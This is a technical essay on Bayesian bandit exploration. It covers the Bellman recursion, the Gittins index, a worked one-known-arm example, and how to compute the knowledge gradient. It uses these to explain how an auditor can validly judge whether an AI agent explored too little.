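# Knowledge gradient and information-directed sampling as yardsticks for judging an agent's exploration

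## What exploration is worth, and why the exact answer is hard to compute

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome. A doctor explores when allocating patients between two treatments, as does a website that rotates page designs or a software agent that tries an unfamiliar tool. Each choice affects both the immediate reward and what the chooser knows later. Researchers study this trade-off through bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with an average reward that it may or may not know, and observes only the reward of the arm it picked. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician W. R. Thompson. It also repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the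 war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

Suppose an agent tries an alternative once or twice, then chooses the same option every time after that. An auditor who has only the record can't tell whether this was a defect or good judgement, since the alternative may have looked poor with little time left to benefit from learning more.

The question has become practical because trained AI agents often behave this way. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents built on large language models chose between two peers to delegate to, over 50 rounds, in 30 independent runs. Agents committed within the first few rounds and so picked the better peer nearly always or nearly never. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a similar short-sighted default in language models and finds that training on bandit tasks improves on it, whether the model imitates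 an expert or learns from rewards. But early commitment is not always a fault. In the small problem solved below, even the best possible agent ends up on the wrong arm in about half of the cases where the arm it tried was the better one. An auditor therefore needs to know what the correct behaviour was before calling an agent's behaviour a defect.

### Beliefs, horizons and two ways of counting losses

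Correct behaviour depends on what the agent had reason to believe at the start. A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown facts before any observation, and Bayes' rule updates it after each reward. The current distribution is the agent's belief state. When every reward is a success or a failure and the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, the belief about an arm depends only on its numbers of successes and failures. An arm with three successes and one failure has an expected success rate of 4/6, because the uniform prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

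A language model that relies on an arm's text label has in effect started with a strong prior. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) attached text labels to the arms and found that informative labels made language models explore less. Their performance improved when the labels matched the rewards and fell severely when they did not. Whether it makes sense for a model to explore less therefore depends on whether the prior it takes from the labels is reasonable.

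The value of exploration also depends on the horizon, the number of choices that remain. Information is very useful when thousands of choices remain and useless after the last one. In problems without an end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 plays the same role. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so the weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as an effective horizon. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten choices.

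Given a prior and a horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy is the rule for acting that earns the highest total reward on average, where the average is over both the prior and chance. Jacko stresses that this policy need not be the best one for every true state of the world, and in his computations another design beats it when the true success rates are 0.1 and 0.3.

Most of the literature scores agents by regret, the expected reward lost compared with someone who already knows the best arm. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, separates the regret for one fixed set of true averages from its average over a prior, the Bayesian regret. The averaged version is the one that matters here. It sets a standard no learner can meet, since learners have to pay for their knowledge. An auditor wants the shortfall instead: the expected reward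 lost compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. The two differ by a constant,

regret of the agent = regret of the Bayes-optimal policy + shortfall of the agent,

so regret is never smaller than shortfall, and a policy with plenty of regret may have no shortfall at all. For two unknown arms with uniform priors, Jacko's exact computations put the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy at around 5 successes over 3,000 choices.

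### The Bellman equation over belief states

In 1956 the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to compute the optimal policy. His method treats the belief state as the position in a game and works backwards from the end. Write b for the belief state, n for the number of choices left, and V_n(b) for the highest expected reward obtainable from there. Then

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big\{\mu_a(b)+\gamma\sum_y P(y\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,y})\Big\},\qquad V_0(b)=0.$$

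The term μ_a(b) is the immediate reward the agent expects from pulling arm a, given its current beliefs b. The sum runs over the possible outcomes y of that pull. Each outcome has probability P(y | b, a) under those beliefs and leads to a revised belief state b_{a,y}, from which the agent continues with one fewer choice left. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, γ equals 1. Taking the maximum selects the arm with the highest total.

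All the value of exploration is in that sum. If a pull could not change any belief, the future term would be the same for every arm, and the agent should take the arm with the highest expected reward. An arm with a lower μ_a(b) can be the best choice only if some outcomes of pulling it would lead the agent to choose differently later and earn more reward by doing so.

### The Gittins index and two popular rules of thumb

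Bellman's recursion has to track the beliefs about all arms jointly. In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones found an important case where the problem splits into one problem per arm. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, explains the construction through a game with two arms, the risky arm being scored and a safe arm that pays a fixed amount λ each time. Playing the safe arm doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so once switching to it is right, staying with it remains right. The game therefore reduces to deciding when to quit the risky arm. The risky arm's score, called its Gittins index, is the λ at which the agent is indifferent at the outset between playing the arm and quitting at once.

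Edwards finds that value by guessing λ, running the recursion for the single risky arm, checking whether playing it has positive value, and halving the interval that must contain the answer. His software computed indices for 5,151 belief states of a success-or-failure arm, to an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes. The optimal policy is then to play whichever arm has the highest index. In *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) call the gap between an arm's index and its expected reward the learning bonus, which is the value of exploring that arm, in units of reward.

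The theorem requires geometrically discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, and pulling one arm must reveal nothing about the others. Lattimore points out that the result fails when the number of choices is fixed, because time spent on one arm reduces what the others can still offer. A finite-horizon version of the index can still serve as an approximation. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016), it came very close to the Bayes-optimal policy in simulations with two success-or-failure arms and horizons up to 70. Jacko is less impressed by the common shortcut of applying the discounted index to a finite problem, which tends to learn less than the optimal policy would.

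Practitioners mostly use simpler rules. Thompson sampling draws one random guess at each arm's average from the agent's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest guess, so it picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best under those beliefs. An upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, usually the observed average plus a margin that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. In their standard forms, neither rule accounts for how many choices are left, so an auditor cannot take either as the definition of correct exploration. Lattimore notes that near the end of the horizon the Gittins index of an arm sinks towards its observed average while the UCB score grows, so a UCB agent keeps giving up reward for information that it will have no chance to use.

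### The known-standard problem, solved exactly

*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) describes an early paper that Lattimore dates to 1956 and credits to Bradt and colleagues. That early paper studied the safe-and-risky game and showed that with one known and one unknown success-or-failure arm and a fixed number of pulls, a single index determines every choice. A version with only two possibilities for the unknown arm is small enough to solve by hand.

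The known arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and the prior probability that it is good is 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, so a first pull has an expected loss of 0.15 compared with the known arm. The problem is to determine when exploring is worth that loss.

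A good arm is three times as likely as a bad one to succeed and a third as likely to fail, so each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 3 and each failure divides them by 3. The odds depend only on the lead d, the number of successes minus the number of failures, and equal 3^d/4. The expected reward m_d is 1/4 plus half the chance that the arm is good.

Let W_n(d) be the extra reward that the agent can expect, with n pulls left and a lead of d, compared with playing the known arm to the end. Since quitting is permanent, the Bellman equation becomes

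$$W_n(d)=\max\Big\{0,\; m_d-\tfrac12+m_d\,W_{n-1}(d+1)+(1-m_d)\,W_{n-1}(d-1)\Big\},\qquad W_0(d)=0.$$

A zero means that the agent should switch to the known arm.

With one pull left, learning has no value, so the agent should play the unknown arm only if its expected reward exceeds 1/2, which takes a lead of 2. With two pulls left and a lead of 1, the unknown arm's expected reward is 0.4643, still below the known arm's 1/2. Playing it nevertheless yields a small expected gain of −0.0357 + 0.4643 × 0.0962 = 0.0089, because a success would make the next pull favourable. The remaining values in the table are calculated in the same way, and a blank marks a value that isn't needed to calculate the opening choice.

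| | Lead 0 | Lead 1 | Lead 2 | Lead 3 | Lead 4 | Lead 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the arm is good | 0.2000 | 0.4286 | 0.6923 | 0.8710 | 0.9529 | 0.9838 |
| Expected reward | 0.3500 | 0.4643 | 0.5962 | 0.6855 | 0.7265 | 0.7419 |
| W, 1 pull left | 0 | 0 | 0.0962 | 0.1855 | 0.2265 | 0.2419 |
| W, 2 left | 0 | 0.0089 | 0.2067 | 0.3710 | 0.4529 | 0.4838 |
| W, 3 left | 0 | 0.0603 | 0.3209 | 0.5610 | 0.6794 | 0.7257 |
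| W, 4 left | 0 | 0.1133 | 0.4549 | 0.7521 | 0.9071 | 0.9676 |
| W, 5 left | 0 | 0.1755 | 0.5903 | 0.9504 | 1.1351 | 1.2098 |
| W, 6 left | 0 | 0.2384 | 0.7336 | 1.1493 | 1.3653 | |
| W, 7 left | 0 | 0.3049 | 0.8775 | 1.3521 | | |
| W, 8 left | 0 | 0.3717 | 1.0254 | | | |
| W, 9 left | 0 | 0.4403 | | | | |
| W, 10 left | 0.0041 | | | | | |

(When the lead exceeds the number of pulls left, no run of failures can make quitting attractive in time, so W is just the number of pulls times the arm's advantage over 1/2. The entry for lead 5 with 5 pulls left needs the value at lead 6 with 4 left, which is 4 × 0.2473 = 0.9891.)

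The opening choice depends on the column for lead 1. If the first pull fails, the chance that the arm is good drops to 1/13 and the agent should quit, so a failure adds no further value. If it succeeds, which happens with probability 0.35, the agent moves to lead 1 with one pull fewer left. To make up for the 0.15, a success must be worth at least 0.15/0.35 = 0.4286.

With 9 pulls left: −0.15 + 0.35 × 0.3717 = −0.0199. Exploring is a mistake.

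With 10 pulls left: −0.15 + 0.35 × 0.4403 = +0.0041. Exploring pays, barely.

Counting how often the optimal agent pulls the unknown arm gives the same figure. With 10 pulls left, the agent starts on the unknown arm and stays while successes outnumber failures. The exception is the last pull, which goes to the known arm if successes lead by only 1. This policy pulls the unknown arm 5.961 times on average if it is good, gaining 0.25 each time, and 1.470 times if it is bad, losing 0.25 each time. Weighted by the prior, the gain is 0.2 × 5.961 × 0.25 = 0.2980 and the loss is 0.8 × 1.470 × 0.25 = 0.2939, a difference of 0.0041.

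In 65 per cent of runs, the optimal agent's first pull of the unknown arm fails, and it spends the remaining nine pulls on the known arm. To an observer, this looks like a half-hearted attempt to explore followed by a complete refusal to adapt, but the agent is acting optimally. Even when the unknown arm is the better one, the policy finishes on the known arm in about half of runs.

The problem also shows how much regret and shortfall can differ. Over 10 pulls, someone who knew which arm was better would earn 5.5 on average. An agent that never tries the unknown arm earns 5.0, so its regret is 0.5. The optimal agent earns 5.0041, so the first agent's shortfall is only 0.0041, less than a hundredth of its regret. Over 9 pulls, never trying the unknown arm is Bayes-optimal, so that agent has a regret of 0.45 and a shortfall of zero. Thompson sampling would choose the unknown arm on the first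 pull with 20 per cent probability, whatever the horizon. With a single pull left, this lowers the expected reward by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 and brings no benefit, because no later pull can use what the agent learns.

The optimal agent never starts with the known arm and switches to the unknown one later. It learns nothing from pulling the known arm, so it would switch with the same beliefs and have less time left to use whatever it then learned.

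The break-even point is sensitive to the prior. If the chance of a good arm is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the same recursion shows that exploration is worthwhile with as few as 5 pulls left, rather than 10. So two people whose priors differ by 0.1 can disagree about whether to explore at every horizon from 5 to 9.

Replacing the fixed horizon with an endless discounted future gives much the same answer. At the break-even point, the agent quits the unknown arm as soon as it has seen at least as many failures as successes. Setting the discounted gain on a good arm equal to the discounted loss on a bad one gives a discount factor of 33/37, about 0.892, or an effective horizon of 9.25 pulls. At that discount factor, the Gittins index of the unknown arm is 1/2. The arm's expected reward is 0.35, so the learning bonus is 0.15, which equals the expected reward the agent gives up on the first pull.

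### Why the recursion stops working

The known-standard problem is easy because a single number, the lead, summarizes everything the agent has learned. Most problems need more than one number. With two unknown success-or-failure arms and uniform priors, the belief state consists of four counts, and there are about 4.6 million possible belief states for up to 100 pulls. With ten such arms, there are twenty counts and roughly 3 × 10^22 belief states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the number of belief states for n arms and h pulls is of order h^(2n). The number therefore grows polynomially with the number of pulls, and each extra arm multiplies it by roughly h².

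The exact answer is still attainable in some cases, and the field has at times given up too early. In 1964, Robert Steck solved a two-armed problem with a horizon of 25 on a Univac. For decades, published exact solutions rarely went past a horizon of about 100, and Jacko quotes a 2017 paper which estimated that a horizon of about 3,500 would require the world's largest supercomputer. Jacko then reached 4,440 on an ordinary machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, taking a few minutes for horizons near 1,000 and a few days for those near 4,000. Up to a horizon of 1,440, he could also store the optimal action for every possible record instead of computing only the opening move. An auditor with two independent arms and success-or-failure rewards should therefore run the recursion.

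That advice does not extend to problems with more arms. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017) reports that the computation required by the direct method explodes with the horizon, and recommends the index, which the user can tabulate once per arm and then look up. But the index requires independent arms and rewards discounted over an endless horizon. If one arm's result gives information about another, as when two tools rely on the same database, the problem no longer separates into single-arm games. If the best arm depends on circumstances that the agent observes before each choice (a contextual bandit), the exact problem is provably intractable, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

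Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, conclude that computing the Bayes-optimal policy, or even storing it, is generally infeasible. They replace the many-step problem with a one-step problem, in which the agent minimises the information ratio. This ratio measures the expected loss of the next choice relative to how much that choice reveals about the best arm. The knowledge gradient is also calculated one step ahead, but it measures the expected improvement in the agent's next decision. Both require only the current belief state and the possible results of one more observation, so they can be computed in many problems where Bellman's recursion cannot.

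## What an exploration flag can validly claim

A flag is a statement that an agent explored too little or too much. It can mean that the agent stopped sampling an arm too early, that it committed permanently to one arm too early, that its whole policy earns too little, or that one particular action was wrong. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of an agent while another is false, so an auditor has to decide which claim to make before using either calculation.

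### Four claims and what each requires

To say that an agent stopped sampling an arm too early, an auditor needs to know the agent's belief state when it stopped, how many choices were left, and how much the best plan for further sampling would have earned. A low sample count proves little by itself. Frazier and Powell show in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that when many alternatives are identical at the outset, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread a measurement budget equally. Auditors can also undervalue further sampling if they ignore the agent's freedom to quit as soon as the results disappoint. *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* accounts for that freedom when it derives the optimal procedure for comparing a known standard with one unknown alternative. Methods that value a single batch of samples, which the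 paper describes as common, leave it out.

Permanent commitment is a stronger claim, since an agent that has stopped sampling an arm may return to it. The usual measure is the suffix failure. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) counts a suffix failure at round t if the agent never picks the best arm from round t to the end of the run. The paper argues that a longer run would not help such an agent, because it can't learn that an arm is best without picking it.

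But this measure uses hindsight, because the auditor knows which arm was best and the agent did not. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that we would expect a learning agent to gradually stop choosing some arms. Sometimes it will drop the best one, as the optimal agent did in the known-standard problem. Jacko cites proofs that under discounting even optimal play has a positive chance of never identifying the best arm, and a proof that the Gittins rule does learn completely in the undiscounted case. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) observes that the knowledge gradient can also settle for a worse arm when finding the best one isn't worthwhile.

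A count of suffix failures is therefore evidence of under-exploration only if it is higher than the Bayes-optimal policy would produce under the same prior and horizon. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* instead uses a UCB rule as its reference, and describes optimal behaviour as mostly choosing the better peer while still occasionally trying the other. A Bayes-optimal agent has no reason to keep trying the other peer once too few rounds remain to make up for the reward lost by doing so. The many runs stuck on the worse peer still look suspicious, but the comparison with UCB doesn't show how many such runs a Bayes-optimal agent would have had.

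To claim that a whole policy earns too little, an auditor needs the agent's average reward over problems drawn from the prior, and the average it should have reached. An agent can commit too early more often than another and still earn more. In *When Greedy Wins*, training lowered the agents' regret, yet the trained agents had more suffix failures than the untrained model. Over a long enough run, though, early commitment also makes a policy earn too little. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) proves that if agents have a fixed chance of giving up on the good arm after a bounded number of pulls, Bayesian regret grows in proportion to time. The regret of a Bayes-optimal policy grows more slowly in standard undiscounted problems, so the agents' shortfall against that policy must eventually grow as well.

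Even a proven shortfall doesn't show that an agent explored badly, since it may have explored well and then used its findings badly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by computing the most reward the agent could have earned from what it had found. If that amount still falls short of the best possible reward, the paper attributes the difference to exploration.

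The claim that a single action was wrong is the hardest to support. Supporting it requires knowing the belief state at that moment and comparing the action taken with an alternative, assuming optimal play after each.

### A guaranteed minimum shortfall

An auditor can prove that a policy falls short without knowing the optimal policy. Write V\* for the expected total reward of the Bayes-optimal policy and V^π for that of some other policy π. Since no policy beats the optimal one on average, V^π is never larger than V\*. Subtracting the agent's own value from both gives

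$$\text{shortfall}=V^*-V^{\text{agent}}\;\ge\;V^{\pi}-V^{\text{agent}}.$$

If the right-hand side is positive, it is a guaranteed minimum shortfall. The policy π can be any policy the auditor can simulate. *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) suggests a greedy policy, a random one, or one that always repeats a single action. An auditor may try several and keep the best, but should then estimate its value again from new simulations, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

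Take an agent that pulls only the known arm in the known-standard problem, with 100 pulls available. It earns 50 on average. Compare it with a simple rule: try the unknown arm, try it again if the first pull succeeds, stay with it if both succeed, and otherwise use the known arm for the rest. The first trial costs 0.15. The second costs 0.0357 and happens 35 per cent of the time, which adds 0.0125. Both trials succeed with probability 0.1625, and each of the 98 remaining pulls then earns 0.0962 more than the known arm would. The rule's net advantage is

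−0.15 − 0.0125 + 98 × 0.1625 × 0.0962 = 1.37.

The agent's shortfall is therefore at least 1.37, whatever the optimal policy turns out to be.

The inequality holds only if π has the same prior, horizon and information as the agent, and only for averages over the prior. The last condition is easy to break. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with explore-then-exploit rules a few lines long on three search tasks, each with a fixed number of queries to find the best solution. In one task, TreeSearch, the model uncovers rewards in a tree where the branches that look best lead to poor rewards. With 48 queries, GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) reached 0.63 of the maximum reward and the simple rule reached 0.96. But the main comparison uses a single instance of each task, and on one instance a rule can win without exploring. In HillSearch, for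 example, the task is to find the highest point of a hidden curve, which lies at about 1.3 in the main instance. A rule that always queries 1.3 first would get a nearly perfect score, but that score would not be evidence about the models. The paper also reports the same trends in further tests on 50 random instances per task, which are closer to what the inequality requires.

In the same paper, JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the 48 queries among four independent runs of the same model and kept the best result. A single run could have made all the same queries, so an optimal single run can't do worse. On TreeSearch, splitting raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.94. The comparison policy consists of the model's own behaviour, so the gain can't come from a rule tuned to the instance.

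This method also works for agents that check too much. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents ordered noisy measurements of candidates, and three of the models used too many of them for re-testing. The researchers then offered a menu of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple model fitted to the agent's own readings. Re-testing fell sharply and the true value of the final picks rose by more than three units, although the models became worse at choosing among the candidates they had measured. Almost all of the gain came from finding better candidates. Because the menu added no measurements, the gain is evidence that the agents could have avoided the earlier loss.

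### Why the argument fails for single actions

The same reasoning does not work for a single choice. Let Q\*(a) be the expected total reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. An action is wrong if some alternative has a higher Q\*. An auditor who simulates each action followed by some simple rule gets only a lower bound on each Q\*. An alternative can have the higher bound even when the agent's action has the higher Q\*, so comparing the bounds does not show that the agent chose wrongly.

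That inference is invalid, as some invented numbers show.

| | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 8.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Alternative | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.9 |

The agent's action is better by 0.4, but the lower bounds make the alternative look better by 0.9. Although both bounds are correct, the simple rule falls short of the true value by 1.8 after the agent's action and by only 0.5 after the alternative. The auditor doesn't see the column of true values, so can't know this.

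A valid test needs an upper bound on the action taken. If L is a lower bound and U an upper bound, then

$$L(\text{alternative})>U(\text{taken})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^*(\text{alternative})-Q^*(\text{taken})\ge L(\text{alternative})-U(\text{taken})>0.$$

In the table, 9.1 is below 10.4, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent's action was wrong. If the upper bound on that action had been 8.9, the action would have been wrong by at least 0.2. An auditor can get upper bounds by solving an easier version of the problem. For example, *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) lets an imaginary agent see information early and penalizes it for doing so.

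Planning programs use the same test to save work. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, survey methods for problems in which the agent can't observe the true state of the world, a class that includes bandits. In their worked example, one action is worth at most 11.5 and another at least 13.7, so the planner can discard the first without computing the exact value of either. They warn that values estimated from random samples don't justify this, because sampling doesn't reliably preserve the bounds. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) likewise criticizes two leading sampling planners because they can never conclusively rule out an action. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) falls between these, with bounds that hold with high probability, so a verdict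 based on such bounds also holds only with high probability.

### False flags and missed shortfalls

Comparing lower bounds tends to undervalue exploration, because an exploratory action gets its value from later choices and a crude rule makes those choices badly. Suppose that 10 pulls remain in the known-standard problem and the auditor's rule is to pull whichever arm currently has the higher expected reward. Even after a success, the unknown arm's expected reward is only 0.4643, below the known arm's 0.5, so the rule returns to the known arm. Opening with the unknown arm then scores 0.35 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.85, against 5.0 for opening with the known arm. With optimal later choices, the true values are 5.0041 and 5.0. An auditor relying on the two scores would wrongly conclude that the optimal agent had wasted a pull, and would raise a false flag, meaning a flag against Bayes-optimal behaviour.

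The knowledge gradient makes this kind of comparison. Edwards and colleagues describe it as one step of improvement on the policy of always pulling the arm with the highest expected reward. Its score for an action is therefore the value of a plan the auditor could simulate, which is a lower bound on the best total reward achievable after that action. Information-directed sampling ranks actions by the information ratio, which doesn't bound total reward in either direction. So it is not evidence of a mistake when an agent's action differs from the one either method would select. An auditor can still use both methods soundly by simulating each as a complete policy and comparing its average total reward with the agent's.

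An agent may have a real exploration shortfall even if neither policy earns more than it does, because the shortfall may be too small, or of the wrong kind, for those policies to expose. This happens in the known-standard problem with 12 pulls left. The rule that demands two successes earns 0.006 less than the known arm alone, so it gives no grounds to flag an agent that never explores. Yet extending the exact recursion to 12 pulls shows that such an agent loses about 0.05. The tests by JafariRaviz and colleagues contain a similar case, though on a single instance. In MaxSatSearch, a puzzle about satisfying hidden constraints, GPT-5 scored 0.78 with its queries in one run and 0.76 with them split four ways. The split run gives no sign of a shortfall, but the simple explore-then-exploit rule scored 0.84.

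Checking an agent's actions one at a time can also miss a shortfall. Ross and colleagues point out that changing only the immediate action may not help when reaching a higher reward takes several changed steps. For example, if an agent never explores and would abandon the unknown arm after one pull whatever the result, replacing its first action with an exploratory pull makes it worse off by 0.15 at every horizon. Yet with 100 pulls left, its policy loses at least 1.37.

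### Postponing exploration and abandoning it

An agent that hasn't tried an arm yet may still try it later, and a short delay loses little reward. In the known-standard problem, someone who knew which arm was better would earn 0.55 per pull on average, so one extra pull can't add more than 0.55 to what the optimal policy earns. A pull of the known arm gives 0.5. Pulling the known arm once and acting optimally afterwards therefore reduces expected reward by at most 0.05, however many pulls remain. With 100 pulls left, never exploring loses at least 27 times as much, even though the first pull is the same in both cases.

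An agent that keeps delaying exploration never explores, and the small losses from each delay add up to the whole shortfall. An agent that pulls the known arm 100 times makes a small mistake on each of the first 91 pulls, when at least 10 remain, including the current one. It makes no mistake on the last nine, because exploring is no longer worthwhile, so an auditor who examined only those pulls would find no fault.

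When one arm is known and the other isn't, an optimal agent explores first or not at all, so the order of pulls can be evidence of a mistake. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves a similar result for two-armed problems with one risky arm. If an agent pulls the known arm for a while and then switches to the unknown one, it has made a mistake at some point (barring exact ties), but it has not abandoned exploration.

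This reasoning doesn't apply when several arms are unknown. An agent may rightly leave one arm for another that looks better, then return when the second does worse than expected. A long absence from an arm can be consistent with optimal play, and a suffix failure shows only that the agent didn't return before the recording ended. If the auditor can run the agent, they can test this more directly by restarting it from the same belief state with many more pulls available and checking whether it goes back.

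## Computing the one-step value of information and the knowledge gradient

The one-step value of information is the expected rise in the value of the best available choice after one more observation. The knowledge gradient (KG) is the same quantity, used as a score for choosing actions. An auditor can compute it even if they can't restart the agent. If it exceeds what the observation would have cost, the agent stopped too early, and its shortfall is at least the difference.

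### From a price for information to a rule for acting

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed a theory that values information by what a decision-maker should be willing to pay for it before deciding. A report that reduces uncertainty but could not change any decision is worth nothing by this measure.

Statisticians later built a sampling rule on the same principle. Gupta and Miescke (1994), in *Bayesian look ahead one stage sampling allocations*, studied how to allocate samples to select the normal distribution with the largest mean. A second paper, *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), covers independent populations with unknown means and a common known variance. Edwards and colleagues credit Gupta and Miescke with originating the knowledge gradient, and say it then seems to have received little study until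 Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik developed its theory in 2008.

Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, credit Frazier with the name "knowledge gradient" and explain it by treating the gain from an experiment as a kind of derivative. The early versions of the method were for problems in which the agent first learns and then chooses once. In 2012 Ilya Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier adapted it to bandits, where every pull also earns a reward. In their tests, which used normally distributed rewards, the method did well against a policy based on an approximate Gittins index.

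### The definition, and arms with two outcomes

Let b be the current belief state and μ_i(b) the expected reward of arm i. If the agent pulls arm a and sees reward Y, its beliefs become b_{a,Y}. The knowledge gradient of arm a is

$$\mathrm{KG}_a(b)=E\big[\max_i \mu_i(b_{a,Y})\big]-\max_i \mu_i(b).$$

To compute an arm's knowledge gradient, an evaluator lists the rewards that one pull could return, updates the agent's beliefs for each, and records the expected reward of whichever arm then looks best. The evaluator averages these figures, weighting each by the probability the agent currently gives to that reward, and subtracts the expected reward of the arm that looks best now.

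The result is never negative. The agent can always ignore the observation and keep its present choice, and doing so does not lower its expected reward, because an arm's new estimate equals the old one on average. The result is positive only if at least one possible reward would change which arm looks best.

A success-or-failure arm needs only two terms. Write p for its expected success rate, p⁺ for the rate after one more success, p⁻ for the rate after one more failure, and C for the highest expected reward among the other arms. Then

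$$\mathrm{KG}=p\,\max(p^+,C)+(1-p)\,\max(p^-,C)-\max(p,C).$$

If the arm trails its best rival, only a success can change the choice, and the formula reduces to p(p⁺ − C), or zero if p⁺ is no higher than C. If the arm leads, only a failure can change the choice, and the value is (1 − p)(C − p⁻), or zero if p⁻ is no lower than C.

In the known-standard problem, when the unknown arm's successes lead its failures by 1, its expected reward is 0.4643. A success would raise that to 0.5962, which is 0.0962 above the known arm's 1/2, so KG is 0.4643 × 0.0962 = 0.0446. At a lead of 2, the unknown arm looks better than the known one, but a failure would put it 0.0357 below, so KG is 0.4038 × 0.0357 = 0.0144. At the start, with a lead of 0, KG is zero because even a success leaves the unknown arm below 1/2. The optimal agent still explores there with 10 pulls left, so a KG of zero does not mean that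 exploring is a mistake.

### A test for stopping too early

Suppose an agent will choose one of two arms and collect a single reward. The known arm has an expected reward of 0.5. The agent has a uniform prior on the unknown arm, so that arm's expected reward is also 0.5. Before choosing, the agent may observe the unknown arm, but each observation subtracts a fixed amount from its reward.

After one success the unknown arm's expected reward is 2/3, and the agent should choose it. After one failure it is 1/3, and the agent should choose the known arm. The two results are equally likely, so the expected reward after one observation is

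½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12,

compared with 1/2 without it. One observation is therefore worth 1/12, or about 0.083.

If an observation reduces the reward by 0.05, an agent that stops without observing loses at least 0.083 − 0.05 = 0.033 compared with taking one observation and then choosing. If the reduction is 0.10, taking one observation and then choosing would leave the agent 0.017 worse off than stopping, so the test gives no reason to flag the agent for stopping.

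Buying more than one observation isn't worthwhile here, though in general several observations might be worth their price when a single one isn't. After the first result, learning the arm's exact success rate would add only 0.042, which is less than either price. So at a price of 0.10 the optimal agent stops at once, and at 0.05 it buys exactly one observation, which makes 0.033 the full shortfall rather than a minimum.

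The value of an observation and what the agent gives up to make it must be in the same units. The figure of 1/12 is for a choice that earns one reward. If a hospital will give the chosen treatment to 1,000 patients, the same observation is worth about 83 extra successes, so a sacrifice that looked too large for one reward can be trivial. An auditor who has a record of the agent's observations but doesn't know how its final choice would be used can't apply the test.

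### Normally distributed rewards

When rewards vary continuously there are infinitely many outcomes to average over, but for normal distributions the average has a simple formula. Suppose the agent's belief about arm a's true average is normal with mean μ_a and variance σ_a², and each observation adds normal noise with variance σ_W². The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the observed reward W:

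$$\mu_a^{\text{new}}=\mu_a+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_W^2}\,(W-\mu_a).$$

Before the pull, the agent expects W to have mean μ_a and variance σ_a² + σ_W², since it is uncertain about both the arm and the noise. The new estimate is therefore normal around the old one, with standard deviation

$$\tilde\sigma_a=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_W^2}}.$$

This is the typical distance one observation moves the estimate. It is close to σ_a if observations are precise and close to zero if they are very noisy.

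Now let Δ be the distance between μ_a and the best expected reward among the other arms. If arm a trails, the observation matters only if it raises the estimate by more than Δ, and the gain is the excess. Writing the movement as σ̃_a Z, with Z a standard normal variable, the expected gain is

$$\mathrm{KG}_a=E\big[\max(\tilde\sigma_a Z-\Delta,\,0)\big]=\tilde\sigma_a\,f\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tilde\sigma_a}\right),\qquad f(z)=z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z),$$

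where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. If arm a leads, a fall of more than Δ is what changes the choice. The normal curve is symmetric, so the formula is the same.

Powell and Ryzhov work through an example with five arms and a noise variance of 1.

| Arm | Expected reward | Standard deviation of belief | Typical movement σ̃ | Distance Δ | KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
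| 1 | 20 | 4 | 3.88 | 8 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 2.85 | 6 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 26 | 3 | 2.85 | 2 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 28 | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.749 |

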